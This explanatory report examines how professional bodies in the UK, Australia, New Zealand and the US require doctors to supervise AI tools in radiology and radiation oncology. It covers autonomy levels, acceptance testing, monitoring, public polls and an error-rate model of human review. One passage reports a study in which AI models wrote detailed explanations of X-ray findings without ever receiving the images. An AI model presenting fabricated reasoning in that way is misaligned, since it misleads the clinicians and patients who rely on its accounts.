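# Clinician supervision of autonomous and generative AI in radiology and radiation oncology

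## What do AI tools do in radiology and radiation oncology, and what does it mean to supervise them?

Radiology uses images of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), to diagnose disease and guide some treatments. Radiation oncology treats cancer with radiation. In the UK, the doctors who practise it are called clinical oncologists, and they also prescribe cancer drugs. Radiologists sign reports and radiation oncologists approve treatment plans, and other people act on these documents. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now contribute to both. These tools are trained models packaged as software that clinics can use on patients' images, text or treatment data.

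The professional bodies of both specialties hold that a qualified doctor must supervise AI tools. What supervision involves depends a good deal on what the tool does and how far its output goes before a doctor looks at it.

### From referral to signed report

A family doctor might refer a patient with a persistent cough for a chest X-ray. The radiology department checks the request and books her in. A radiographer (a technologist, in American usage) takes the image, which goes to the hospital's archive and joins a worklist, the queue of studies waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist compares the image with any earlier ones, reads it with the family doctor's question in mind, then dictates and signs a report. The family doctor usually acts on the report without seeing the image.

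AI can be used at almost any step in this path. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of how radiologists work with AI, lists image acquisition, triage, interpretation and reporting among these steps. At acquisition, the software is often built into the scanner, where it shortens MRI scans or helps reconstruct CT images.

Triage tools search each new study for urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung or bleeding inside the skull, and move suspicious studies up the reading list. The radiologist still reads the images. The review describes a simulation in which triage cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. However, the longest waits could grow unless the department built in safeguards, because a study that the tool wrongly passes as normal moves down the list. The gain was smaller in live use at one hospital, where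 the mean wait for CT scans that showed a clot in the arteries of the lung fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes.

Detection tools mark a region that may be abnormal, such as a nodule in the lung. A tool's sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy cases it clears. Suppose a tool scores 90% on both and runs on 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 10 show a cancer. It flags 9 of the 10 cancers and 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so only one flag in twelve is a cancer. If cancer were more common among the patients, a larger share of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

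Measurement tools quantify visible features of an image, such as the diameter of a lesion or the volume of an organ, that a radiologist would otherwise measure by hand.

Report-drafting tools are a form of generative AI, which produces new text or images. Some rely on a large language model, a generative model that is trained on text and can write, summarise and answer questions in ordinary language. It can turn a radiologist's dictated findings into a tidy report. A vision–language model also takes in the image and writes the findings itself, so the radiologist must also check whether the proposed findings match the image. According to the review, one early system of this kind, Flamingo-CXR, produced draft chest X-ray reports that experts rated clinically acceptable, though under constrained conditions.

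### From planning scan to treatment

If the X-ray leads to a diagnosis of lung cancer and the patient chooses radiotherapy, she has a planning CT scan, lying exactly as she will lie for treatment. The next step is contouring, in which the oncologist outlines the tumour on the scan, with a margin around it, and the organs at risk. These are healthy organs near the tumour whose dose the team has to limit, here the heart, gullet and spinal cord. A medical physicist or a dosimetrist (a specialist in treatment planning) then uses planning software to set the direction and strength of the beams, so that the prescribed dose covers the tumour while the organs at risk stay within their limits. The oncologist reviews the resulting dose map and approves the plan, and a physicist checks it. Radiographers deliver the treatment in a series of sessions, often over several weeks.

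Auto-contouring software draws the outlines used in treatment planning, and automated planning software proposes the beams and the dose. Other tools check finished plans for mistakes, and a few assist during treatment delivery. Unlike a mark on an X-ray, an AI contour is an input to the planning software. If the outline stops a few millimetres short of the tumour's edge, the software treats the missing strip as tissue outside the target, so the plan can meet all its dose limits and still be wrong.

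### How widely clinics use them

The UK has the fullest counts of AI use because the heads of all its radiology departments and cancer centres answer a yearly survey by the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR), the professional body for both specialties. The 2024 survey found AI tools in 69% of radiology departments and 63% of cancer services, according to the RCR's *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026). A year later the shares were 75% and 81% (RCR, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, June 2026). The RCR's *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* and *Clinical Oncology Census 2025* break the use down by task.

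| Setting | Task | Share using AI for it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology departments | Interpreting images | 58% |
| | Acquiring images | 41% |
| | Prioritising images | 26% |
| | Staff rotas | 13% |
| | Referrals and appointments | 12% |
| | Drafting reports | 11% |
| Cancer centres | Contouring tumours or organs at risk | 81% |
| | Quality assurance and plan checks | 35% |
| | Drafting reports | 26% |

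A department counts as using AI in these figures if it has just one tool in use, so they don't measure the share of patients whose scans pass through AI. The figure for acquisition may also be too low, since staff can overlook software built into a scanner. Use also varied widely around the national averages. In radiology, every hospital in Northern Ireland used AI, but only 38% of Scottish health boards did.

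Figures from elsewhere are patchier. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had 1,039 radiology tools on its list of authorised AI products by the start of 2026, nearly 80% of the total, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). However, a product can be on the list and have hardly any users. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reported that about 47% of the 215 Society of Breast Imaging members who answered a survey had put cancer-detection software into practice. In one network of 20 centres, 91% of radiologists had used AI tools, Lynn Antonopoulos reported in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America. These two groups may not be representative of radiologists in general.

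The British censuses also covered the tools' effect on workload, which differed between the two specialties. Among radiology departments that used AI for interpretation, 13% reported less work and 15% reported more. Among cancer centres that used it for contouring, 76% reported less. A doctor has to check the output in both cases. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that stroke software slowed reporting down, because it was often wrong and radiologists then had to explain why in the report. The college attributes the success of auto-contouring to mature software and familiar users. What the tool replaces probably matters too, since an oncologist who corrects an outline no longer has to draw it, while a radiologist who receives a mark on an image still has to read the rest of the image.

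### Degrees of autonomy

How much checking a tool gets depends partly on what happens to its output if nobody does anything. The chest X-ray shows the range.

A tool with the least autonomy only advises. For example, it draws a box around a shadow in the right lung, and the radiologist reads the whole image and writes the report. A tool with more autonomy drafts a report, such as one describing the lungs as clear, but a radiologist must sign it before it leaves the department. A tool with even more autonomy acts while a doctor can still intervene. It might hold the report of clear lungs for an hour, then send it to the family doctor unless a radiologist stops it. A fully autonomous tool could send the report without a radiologist ever opening the image.

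The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* offers a more formal scale, which the panel in charge of it revised in May 2026. CPT is the set of codes with which American doctors describe their services, and the appendix sorts software by its output. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without a score or a conclusion. Augmentative software derives a score, index or category that contributes to the patient's care. Autonomous software reaches an interpretation by itself, and it comes in three levels:

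- Level I: the software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a physician has to accept or reject the recommendation.
- Level II: the software's recommendation will take effect, but a physician first gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel it, for example through an alert.
- Level III: the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician steps in, while a physician reviews its performance, typically over many such actions.

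The scale fits the X-ray example only loosely. A draft report that proposes a diagnosis comes closest to Level I, which the association already labels autonomous even though a doctor decides every case. Most writers on radiology use the word more narrowly. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, or RANZCR (2024), applies it to systems that can operate with limited human intervention. The distinction that matters for the patient is between tools whose output waits for a clinician and tools whose output takes effect with little or no review of the individual case. Most of the debate about autonomous AI concerns only the second kind. A tool has a human in the loop when a clinician reviews each output before it affects a patient. The report that goes out after an hour without a response doesn't meet that definition, because it's possible that nobody looked at it. Every level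 of the American scale involves a physician, if only in the background. The Royal College of Radiologists wrote in January 2026 that autonomous AI is not currently permissible in the UK.

A department can also drift up this scale without changing the software. A triage tool is only advisory as long as radiologists read the whole queue promptly. If a backlog leaves studies marked as low priority waiting for weeks, the tool in practice determines which patients get a timely diagnosis.

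### Three things that "supervision" can mean

In everyday use, supervising an AI tool means reviewing its output for each patient and accepting, changing or rejecting it. Rejecting or changing an output is called an override. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, assigns this task to a qualified end-user, a licensed physician who could do the same work without the tool and is trained to judge whether its output is valid. The reviewer has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

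Supervision can also mean tracking a tool's performance across many patients. Performance can decline over time, which is known as drift, often because the patients, scanners or software have changed. Drift is hard to notice by reviewing individual cases. Suppose a department installs a new X-ray machine, and a detection tool that used to miss one lung nodule in ten now misses two. A radiologist who sees five nodules a month would go from seeing one miss every two months to one a month, and would have little reason to suspect a problem. A department that sees 500 nodules a year and counts the misses would find 100 where it expected 50. Such checks by the clinic are called post-deployment monitoring. They differ from post-market surveillance, which is the manufacturer's legal duty to track the safety of a device it has sold.

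The third meaning is governance, or deciding which tools a clinic uses and on what terms. The American College of Radiology assigns this to a group that includes at least one imaging physician alongside technical and administrative staff. The group keeps an inventory of tools, decides when to withdraw one, and oversees local acceptance testing, in which the clinic checks whether a tool performs as expected, usually on its own patients' data, before relying on it.

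These jobs often fall to different people, who cannot do each other's. The radiologist on a night shift can override a wrong result but may not know that the vendor updated the software last week. The governance group, which can switch the tool off, will not be there overnight to catch a nodule the tool misses.

### Who has authority over what

Four kinds of institution have a say in all this, and their powers differ.

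A device regulator, which is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in the UK and the FDA in the United States, judges the product. The manufacturer submits evidence that the tool is safe and effective for an intended use, meaning the task, patients and setting for which it may be used. Some software is not regulated as a device. For example, the American practice parameter covers generative tools that the FDA does not currently regulate as devices.

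Licensing bodies judge doctors and can restrict or remove their licences. The General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors who may practise in the UK, and state medical boards do the same in the United States.

A court judges a particular event, normally after a patient has been harmed, and decides whether the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer has to pay. It compares the doctor's conduct with a legal standard of care. Courts have so far heard few cases in which a healthcare AI tool failed, and the Royal College of Radiologists links the lack of cases to its members' unease about liability.

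A professional college is a membership body that publishes guidance on good practice but cannot take a tool off the market or a doctor off the register. The American College of Radiology has more than 40,000 members, including radiologists, radiation oncologists and medical physicists, and its council approved the AI parameter at its 2026 annual meeting. According to its preamble, the parameter is an educational tool and does not establish a legal standard of care. Courts have taken different views of such documents. The College cites a 2013 case in which the Supreme Court of Iowa declined to treat one of the College's earlier standards, on X-ray-guided procedures, as a national rule about who may perform them. It also cites a concurring opinion in a 2003 Arizona case, which held that specialist bodies' published standards are useful in working out what a doctor owed the patient. A college's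 guidance can therefore be used as evidence in court, even though it is not legally binding.

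## What do the professional bodies require?

The most detailed requirements come from two colleges. RANZCR, which represents both radiologists and radiation oncologists, has published a chapter of practice standards and two position papers on AI. The American College of Radiology's council approved a parameter in 2026. Both want a specialist to make the final decision about each patient, and both hold the practice responsible for the tools it chooses. They differ on who counts as a suitable user and in how often they write "must" instead of "should".

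### RANZCR's practice standards

RANZCR's *Standards of Practice for Clinical Radiology* (2020) covers how to run a radiology practice, from resuscitation equipment to reporting from home. In July 2020, the College's radiology faculty approved version 11.2, which added a chapter on AI. RANZCR's *Artificial Intelligence* page directs radiologists to that chapter and describes a separate set of AI standards for radiation oncology as under consultation.

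The chapter pairs each standard with indicators, meaning the evidence a practice needs to show that it complies. The indicators for the standard on record keeping, for instance, include a register of the risks the practice has considered and, for each patient, a note of which software and version ran on the images. If a version later turns out to be faulty, the practice can use these notes to find the patients affected.

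Every practice, whether a hospital department or a private clinic, must put a radiologist in charge of AI. The chapter calls this person the chief radiologist information officer. The job need not be full-time, and a small practice can give the duties to an existing radiologist. The officer guides the choice of tools, oversees staff training and reviews software updates before the practice installs them. The officer also sits on the practice's AI governance body, has direct access to senior management, and reports adverse events to the regulator and the manufacturer.

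Before adopting a tool, the practice must check that the developer consulted relevant medical experts and used independent datasets to train, validate and test it. Testing a tool on the images it learned from would overstate its performance. The developer must also disclose which kinds of patients and makes of scanner the testing included, so that the practice can compare them with its own.

The chapter forbids tools that keep learning while a practice uses them on patients. Test results would be a poor guide to a tool that had changed since the test. A developer can train a parallel copy, but nobody may use it in patient care until someone has tested its performance. The practice must also schedule a first performance audit, within six months for low-risk uses, and further audits after that.

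Some of the requirements are hard to meet in full. The medical team must be able to understand and explain how a tool generally works, how it reached a conclusion and with what confidence, yet the chapter acknowledges that AI results can be difficult to interpret. A radiologist could probably explain the general method of a neural network trained on many thousands of images and quote its accuracy figures, but could seldom say exactly why it marked one shadow and not another.

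The chapter makes the practice ultimately responsible for selecting, introducing and monitoring a tool, and the radiologist ultimately responsible for the diagnosis and the patient's care. The radiologist must use clinical judgement to combine the tool's output with everything else known about the patient. If a practice ran a tool designed for adults on children's X-rays and a radiologist accepted a wrong result, the practice would answer for using the tool on children and the radiologist for the report. Before a tool goes live, the governing body has to consider who is responsible for what, including the supplier's share.

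The chapter is less definite about how much a tool may do by itself. The officer and the radiology team decide how autonomous it is in their own clinic and which tasks they should not delegate to technology, but the chapter doesn't list any such tasks. On a literal reading, a team could let a tool work with little supervision, although this would be hard to reconcile with the radiologist's responsibility for every diagnosis.

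### RANZCR's position papers of 2024

RANZCR's *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) advocates keeping a human in the loop. Its companion paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), stresses that users should understand a tool's risks and specific requirements before using it in a clinical setting. Both papers are for radiologists and radiation oncologists.

RANZCR's own summary of the two papers reduces them to four recommendations:

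- Before adopting a tool, check that it is clinically validated and complies with local regulations.
- Keep sensitive patient information out of publicly available AI tools.
- Monitor tools continuously.
- Always involve qualified healthcare professionals in interpreting and using the output.

The second recommendation is aimed mainly at generative AI. A doctor who pastes a named patient's report into a public chatbot to shorten it may breach confidentiality, even if the result is perfect. The summary also warns of output that is wrong but looks right. For example, a draft report might describe a normal gallbladder in a patient who had theirs removed years ago. Thousands of genuine reports contain such a sentence, so its wording would not alert the reader.

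The summary is firmer on autonomous AI. It states that human professionals must remain involved in decisions however advanced the technology becomes, and it mentions no level of accuracy at which a tool would be exempt. It also says people should be able to understand a tool's output both when they use it and afterwards. Being able to understand it afterwards matters when a department investigates an error months later.

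The College is not entirely consistent about who should oversee AI. The summary refers to qualified healthcare professionals, which could include a radiographer or a medical physicist. RANZCR's *AI Used for Treatment must have Doctor Oversight*, the media release that accompanied the papers, calls for a specialist doctor. In radiotherapy, a dosimetrist who checked an AI contour might satisfy the first wording, but the second would require an oncologist. AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* quoted the College's president, John Slavotinek, as saying that the College was asking its members to "closely supervise AI". He also said that AI could free up specialists' time and end backlogs.

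The 2020 chapter has to be read broadly to cover generative tools, because it defines AI as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions and has nothing specific on software that generates text. It also requires practices to test each tool on benchmark cases, for which the correct output is known. This works well for a tool that classifies an X-ray as showing a fracture or not. But a large language model may word the same findings differently each time, so a practice would have to judge whether two reports mean the same thing before it could mark either one right or wrong.

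### The American parameter

The American College of Radiology gave members until 26 September 2025 to comment on a draft of its AI practice parameter, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR issues draft of AI practice parameters, technical standards* (2025). Its council approved the parameter in May 2026. The College's parameters normally take effect on 1 October of the year they are approved. The provisions described below come from Resolution 13, the version put to the council, and the final wording may differ in places.

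The parameter covers generative tools and tools that detect, prioritise, diagnose or measure. It excludes software that acquires or reconstructs images or handles purely business tasks such as scheduling. It also does not cover radiotherapy contouring or planning.

#### The qualified end-user

A qualified end-user needs both independent skill in the task and training in the particular tool. An emergency doctor who cannot interpret a brain CT scan to a specialist's standard is unqualified, however accurate the software is. A radiologist with twenty years' experience is also unqualified if she does not know what the tool does or where it tends to go wrong.

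The first test rules out using AI to make up for missing expertise, because someone who could not have read the scan alone has little basis for noticing that the software misread it. It also limits how much AI can help a hospital with no radiologist on site. The staff who most need help with a scan don't qualify to use the tool, so they would still have to send the scan to a radiologist elsewhere.

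An apparent earlier draft of the parameter defined the end-user as a licensed practitioner who could interpret medical images independently. Resolution 13 changed "practitioner" to "physician", which excludes other licensed staff. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists published guidance on image-analysis tools in October 2026. According to Latest Health News' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2026), the guidance is intended for radiologists, reporting radiographers, sonographers and other trained professionals who report images. An experienced reporting radiographer could therefore work with an AI tool in Britain but would not be a qualified end-user in the United States.

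The parameter cites the American College of Radiology's 2024 working draft of model legislation as a source for its definition. This suggests that the College wants the definition in law, where it would have more force than in a parameter.

Qualified end-users should know what kind of input a tool needs, what the FDA cleared it for, and how the scanner, the patient's characteristics and how common the disease is affect its results. They should also know when the tool has run, so that a radiologist who sees no mark on an image can tell whether the software found nothing or never analysed the scan.

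#### The governance group

RANZCR makes one radiologist the central figure within a wider governing body. The American College of Radiology gives the work to the governance group as a whole, although an imaging physician should be able to lead it. The other members may be medical physicists, IT specialists, data scientists, technologists, administrators and lawyers. A small practice is unlikely to employ all of these, so the parameter lets one person fill several roles and lets practices draw on support from a larger organisation, a regional network or the vendor.

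Help from a vendor could create a conflict of interest, because the parameter expects the group's members to be impartial. A manufacturer should not take part when the group discusses the manufacturer's product. A practice that relies on the vendor to analyse a tool's performance still needs someone independent to decide whether it is good enough.

Within a practice, a radiologist who wants a new tool brings the request to the group. If she belongs to the group, she should leave the decision to the other members. The group keeps minutes of its decision, the risks it accepted and the conditions under which it would withdraw the tool. For each tool in use, the practice should also keep a record of the version, the intended use, the test results and who has completed the training.

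#### Acceptance testing

Qualified end-users should carry out the local acceptance testing after the group has agreed what counts as acceptable performance. For example, the group might require a fracture detector to find at least 90 of 100 known fractures and raise no more than 15 false alarms on 100 normal X-rays. If the group set these thresholds after seeing the results, it would be tempted to choose ones the tool had already met.

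The test images should come from different makes of scanner, vary in quality, and include low-dose images where the practice uses them. A practice that treats children should state which age groups it included. Some practices run the test on a system separate from patient care, while others first release the tool to a few users.

The parameter sets no pass mark or minimum number of images, although it suggests that data scientists can help choose the number. A larger test measures a tool's accuracy more precisely. If a tool finds 90 of 100 fractures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. Finding 900 of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 88% and 92%. Few small practices could assemble 1,000 confirmed fractures, and even fewer could assemble that many cases of a rare disease. For them, acceptance testing will catch a tool that fails badly on their scanners,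 but it cannot confirm the manufacturer's figures with much precision.

#### Review of each case

The American parameter recommends that only qualified end-users use AI tools, and it advises against communicating or permanently storing an output until a qualified end-user has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. Together, these recommendations amount to review of each case, although the parameter does not explicitly say that a physician must review every output. It also tells practices to consider whether their tools release results directly into the patient's record, and whether patients or other clinicians can see them there. This implies that not every practice holds results back for review.

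The recommendation could be awkward to follow with stroke software, for example. A tool might find a probable blocked artery in the brain and alert the stroke team before a radiologist has opened the scan. The alert may save time in an emergency, but it also communicates an AI output that no qualified end-user has yet put into a report.

The parameter suggests more oversight for generative tools that the FDA does not regulate, with more resources for monitoring, a legal review and perhaps a review by the institutional review board, the committee that examines the ethics of research on people. It treats foundation models, which are large models with broad training, as a special case. In imaging, they might describe everything visible on a scan instead of looking for one disease. According to the parameter, no company was marketing one for such use on patients in the United States at the time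 of writing. The document warns that these models can behave unpredictably, that they have little clinical validation, and that liability for malpractice is unclear.

### Joint statements and other bodies

RANZCR and the American College of Radiology had already worked on a statement with the Canadian Association of Radiologists, the European Society of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady et al., 2024), is for radiologists, practice managers, software buyers and others who have to tell a well-tested product from one that may not work as advertised. Five publishers issued the same text, with small differences in style and spelling. RSNA presents it as guidance for the profession. It covers tools from development to monitoring, so it addresses developers as well as clinics.

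It is the clearest sign that the European and Canadian societies share the general approach of the other three. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* (2026) notes that the Canadian association has also issued its own position papers on the use and ethics of AI in radiology.

Radiation oncologists have fewer detailed rules to follow than radiologists, even though contouring is among the most common uses of AI in either specialty. RANZCR's radiation oncology standards are described as under consultation, and the American parameter covers only imaging. The European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published a joint guideline in 2024. *Real‐world implementation patterns and perceptions of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026), a survey of professionals in the field, describes the guideline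 as a specific framework for putting AI into use. The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) was not a partner in that guideline or in the five-society statement.

The RCR stated in a consultation draft that radiologists would continue to issue the reports that other doctors act on, with a human in the loop, even after departments adopt AI. It pointed out that radiologists also consider symptoms, earlier images and blood tests, and will often challenge an algorithm's conclusions.

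The Ghana Association of Radiologists was blunter, warning that centres relying on AI reports without a licensed doctor's authorisation must stop immediately or risk legal and regulatory consequences, according to NewsGhana's *Ghana Radiologists Reject Unsupervised AI Imaging Reports*. The association cannot impose most of these consequences itself, and it urged the authorities to strengthen enforcement.

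### How the requirements compare

The table sets out the main provisions of the two colleges, with the verbs "must" and "should" reflecting the strength of the original wording.

| | RANZCR standards, 2020 | RANZCR position papers, 2024 | American College of Radiology parameter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use a tool | Clinicians, who must first train in its use | Qualified healthcare professionals (a specialist doctor, in the media release) | Only a qualified end-user should use it |
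| Review of each case | Radiologist must apply clinical judgement to the output | Human in the loop | Qualified end-user should put the output into a report before anyone communicates or stores it |
| Monitoring | Practice must audit tools every year | Users should monitor tools continuously | Practice should monitor tools continuously |
| Accountability | Radiologist for patient care, practice for the choice and monitoring of tools | Doctors must keep tools safe, according to the College's president | Practice and qualified end-user both bear responsibility and liability |
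| Autonomous use | Lead radiologist and team set the degree of autonomy | Humans must remain involved in decisions | No separate rule, but output should go through a qualified end-user |
| Generative use | No separate rule | Users should check output thoroughly and keep patient data out of public tools | Practice should add oversight if the FDA does not regulate the tool |
| Force | Professional standards | Recommendations to members | Educational tool that sets no legal standard of care |

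RANZCR's standards use "must" by far the most often. They require a practice to check its own compliance every year, but the AI chapter sets no penalty for a breach. The document also has a disclaimer that its information is general and no substitute for legal advice. Its "must" therefore describes what the College considers acceptable practice, which a regulator or court could take into account but would not have to follow.

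The American parameter mostly uses "should". Some of its wording is weaker than the earlier draft's, and some is stronger. The draft said that IT staff "must" keep the system secure, but Resolution 13 says "should". The draft encouraged extra training after a tool had been in use for a while, whereas Resolution 13 requires it after every new version or change of intended use. The draft also let practices decide whether to track how often doctors override a tool, while the resolution says that they should log it.

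A "should" can still influence behaviour, because a doctor who departs from the guidance may have extra documentation to write. The parameter's preamble accepts that a conscientious doctor may depart from the guidance for good reason, but it suggests considering a note in the patient's record to explain any substantial departure.

The gap between the two documents may also narrow as the American College of Radiology turns its guidance into a standard that practices can pass or fail. The college already awards a designation, ARCH-AI, to imaging facilities that use AI responsibly. In May 2026 its council backed developing a formal accreditation programme, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM: Quality management needed for successful use of imaging AI*. Tessa Cook, who chaired the parameter's writing committee, said that accreditation takes time to build and that the technology has to be in use first.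 The council still has to approve the accreditation process itself.

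## Why do they treat supervision as essential?

The professional bodies give several reasons for keeping a doctor in charge of AI output. A tool answers a narrower question than the doctor does, and its accuracy can fall in a new hospital. Its mistakes can look convincing, and its reasoning is often hidden. Patients also expect a doctor to be involved. Most of these are reasons to distrust a tool that works alone, not evidence that a doctor's review makes the result safer. That depends on how many errors the doctor corrects and how many she adds.

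### A narrower question

An emergency doctor who requests a head CT for a confused patient wants to know what is causing the confusion. A tool that looks for bleeding checks for only one possible cause, and could correctly find no bleeding in a scan that shows a tumour. For this reason, the Royal College of Radiologists proposed in its consultation draft that AI platforms should send a list of the abnormalities they looked for with every result. The radiologist's report goes further by giving a tentative diagnosis and the likely alternatives, then advising on the next step, which often depends on local services.

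The patient's history can also change what an image means. A hazy patch on a chest X-ray is probably pneumonia in a patient with a fever, but it may be scarring in a patient who had radiotherapy to that part of the chest six months ago. A tool that receives only the image cannot tell these patients apart. The American College of Radiology and RSNA made a similar argument in an earlier letter to the FDA about autonomous AI. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI*, they warned that removing the radiologist would also remove the context he or she brings to each image.

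This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Outlining the heart on a planning scan requires little knowledge of the patient's history, but outlining a tumour may depend on biopsy results and other scans. The gap between what doctors and tools know about a patient could also narrow. Brady and colleagues noted in the five-society statement that some newer tools help to analyse a patient's history, and radiologists don't always have the full history themselves, because a request form may contain little more than the word "cough". The argument is a good reason for a doctor to write the report, but a weaker reason for a doctor to recheck the tool's answer to its own narrow question.

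### Accuracy in new settings

A tool's error rate in use can differ from its error rate in testing if the scanners, scan settings or patients are different. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of tools that look for bleeding inside the skull, found that the sensitivity of commercial tools was 7.7 percentage points lower in real-world use than in controlled tests. The relative fall was 8.1%, which implies that sensitivity dropped from about 95% to 87%, so the tools would miss about 13 of every 100 bleeds instead of 5. For epidural bleeds, which collect between the skull and the brain's outer lining, sensitivity fell by 13.4 percentage points.

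The researchers suggest several causes, including differences in patients and CT settings, and poorer images in emergency departments. If the two sets of results came from different studies, as is common in a meta-analysis, some of the gap may be due to differences between the studies rather than a change in any one tool's performance.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covers six studies that tested tools on outside data. All six found lower performance than in the original tests, but the size of the drop varied widely. Harper and colleagues tested a neural network on a new group of older trauma patients. Its sensitivity hardly changed (85% against 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means 30 false alarms instead of 6 among 100 patients without the condition. At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues tested a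 tool across different hospitals, and its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. The review suggests that training on good data from many hospitals may limit the loss.

A larger body of evidence supports this. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites an earlier review in which 81% of published tests on outside data showed a decline in performance. In about a quarter, the area under the curve, a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, fell by at least 0.10.

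A tool's accuracy can also change after a hospital has used it for years. Brady and colleagues describe a commercial breast-screening tool whose update substantially changed the share of women it would recall for more tests, so its users had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a mammogram.

The colleges also worry that tools will work less well for some groups of patients. The Royal College of Radiologists cited news stories reporting that AI tools used by English councils played down women's health problems and that AI for diagnosing skin cancer was less accurate on darker skin. Neither example comes from radiology. The older trauma patients in Harper's study are a closer example, though they may have differed from the original group in more than age.

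A fall in accuracy is hard to notice one patient at a time, so it is at least as strong a reason for local testing and monitoring as for review of each case. Case review still protects the patient if the radiologist reads the whole scan, because she might find a bleed that the tool missed. She will not find it if she looks only at the places the tool has marked.

### Convincing mistakes and hidden reasoning

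RANZCR warns that even a small mistake in diagnosing or treating cancer can have serious consequences. Some mistakes are also hard to spot, such as a report of a normal gallbladder in a patient who no longer has one, or a contour that stops just short of a tumour's edge.

Asking the tool to explain its output may not help. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* describes a Stanford study, not yet peer reviewed, in which leading AI models did well on medical benchmark tests without receiving the X-rays. The models also produced detailed explanations of findings in those missing images. The study shows that a detailed explanation is poor evidence that a model used the image, but it does not measure how often the same models would be wrong when given the image.

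Many tools are what Brady and colleagues call "black boxes" and give no explanation for their output, which makes it harder to check. If a colleague reports a fracture that a radiologist cannot see, she can ask him to point to it and say why he thinks it is recent. If a tool returns only the word "fracture", she has to search the image herself and decide whether the tool is wrong or she has missed something.

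Brady and colleagues do not reject a tool just because its reasoning is hidden, but they suggest that its developers may need to provide stronger evidence of performance, including tests at several centres and trials in settings like those where clinics will use it. That seems reasonable, since doctors also rely on drugs whose mechanism they don't fully understand if trials show that the drugs work.

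However, convincing mistakes are an awkward argument for supervision, because errors that are harder to recognise could do more damage if nobody checked, but a check is also less likely to catch them. Oncology News Australia quoted RANZCR's president, John Slavotinek, as saying in the College's 2024 media release that humans and machines process information in quite separate ways. If so, they may make different mistakes, which is a more hopeful argument because a check works best when the checker is unlikely to repeat the error. A radiologist might easily dismiss a skin fold that a tool had mistaken for a collapsed lung, but would be less help with a faint nodule that both tend to miss.

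### What patients expect

In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists wrote that 80% of the public supported some use of AI in radiology as long as there was sufficient clinical oversight. The figure comes from a poll of 1,021 adults in Great Britain in December 2024, which the College published in Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). One question asked which of several arrangements came closest to the respondent's view:

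| Preferred arrangement | Share |
|---|---|
| Radiologist examines the scan, with AI as an aid | 39% |
| AI works independently and a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI works without a radiologist's input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The three answers that include AI add up to 80%, so the College's figure appears to include the 5% who wanted no radiologist. Another 13% wanted a doctor and no AI, and 75% chose both, so 88% wanted a doctor. The poll therefore supports the College's main point, although the 80% figure is a slightly loose summary of the results.

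A newer poll suggests that the public is less insistent on professional review of every decision. For King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), Focaldata asked 2,093 UK adults in March 2026 when they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional's review. They could choose more than one answer. Only 36% said that a professional would always have to review the decision, including 47% of people aged 65 and over and 21% of those aged 18 to 24. Some 27% would accept no review for minor or non-urgent conditions, and 23% would accept it once AI had been proven as accurate as professionals.

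The two polls are hard to compare directly because the College asked people which arrangement they preferred for scans, while King's College London asked what they would tolerate across healthcare. Someone could prefer a radiologist and still accept AI for a sprained ankle. *Patient Views on AI in Radiology*, which summarises a survey of people attending hospital for scans, also found that most supported AI but trusted it less to make decisions on its own.

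People's trust in doctors also depends on the circumstances. In the King's College London poll, 58% trusted a doctor more than AI to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke. The share fell to 45% when the question described the doctor as at the end of a long, busy shift.

A hospital has good reason to respect these preferences, because patients who distrust how it reads their scans may stay away. But the preferences are not evidence that review works, because many people presumably want a doctor to check the tool on the assumption that she will catch its mistakes.

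### When review reduces errors

Suppose a tool gives a wrong output in a share *e* of cases. A doctor reviews every output and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones. She also wrongly overrides a share *o* of the correct ones. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first part is the tool's errors that get past the doctor, and the second is the errors she introduces.

Suppose a tool with a 5% error rate produces 1,000 outputs, 50 wrong and 950 right. If the doctor corrects 60% of the errors, 20 remain. If she also wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, she adds 19 errors. The total is 39, or 3.9%, so her review has helped. If she corrects only 30% of the errors, 35 remain, and the same 19 bring the total to 54, or 5.4%. In that case, the patients would have been slightly better off without her review.

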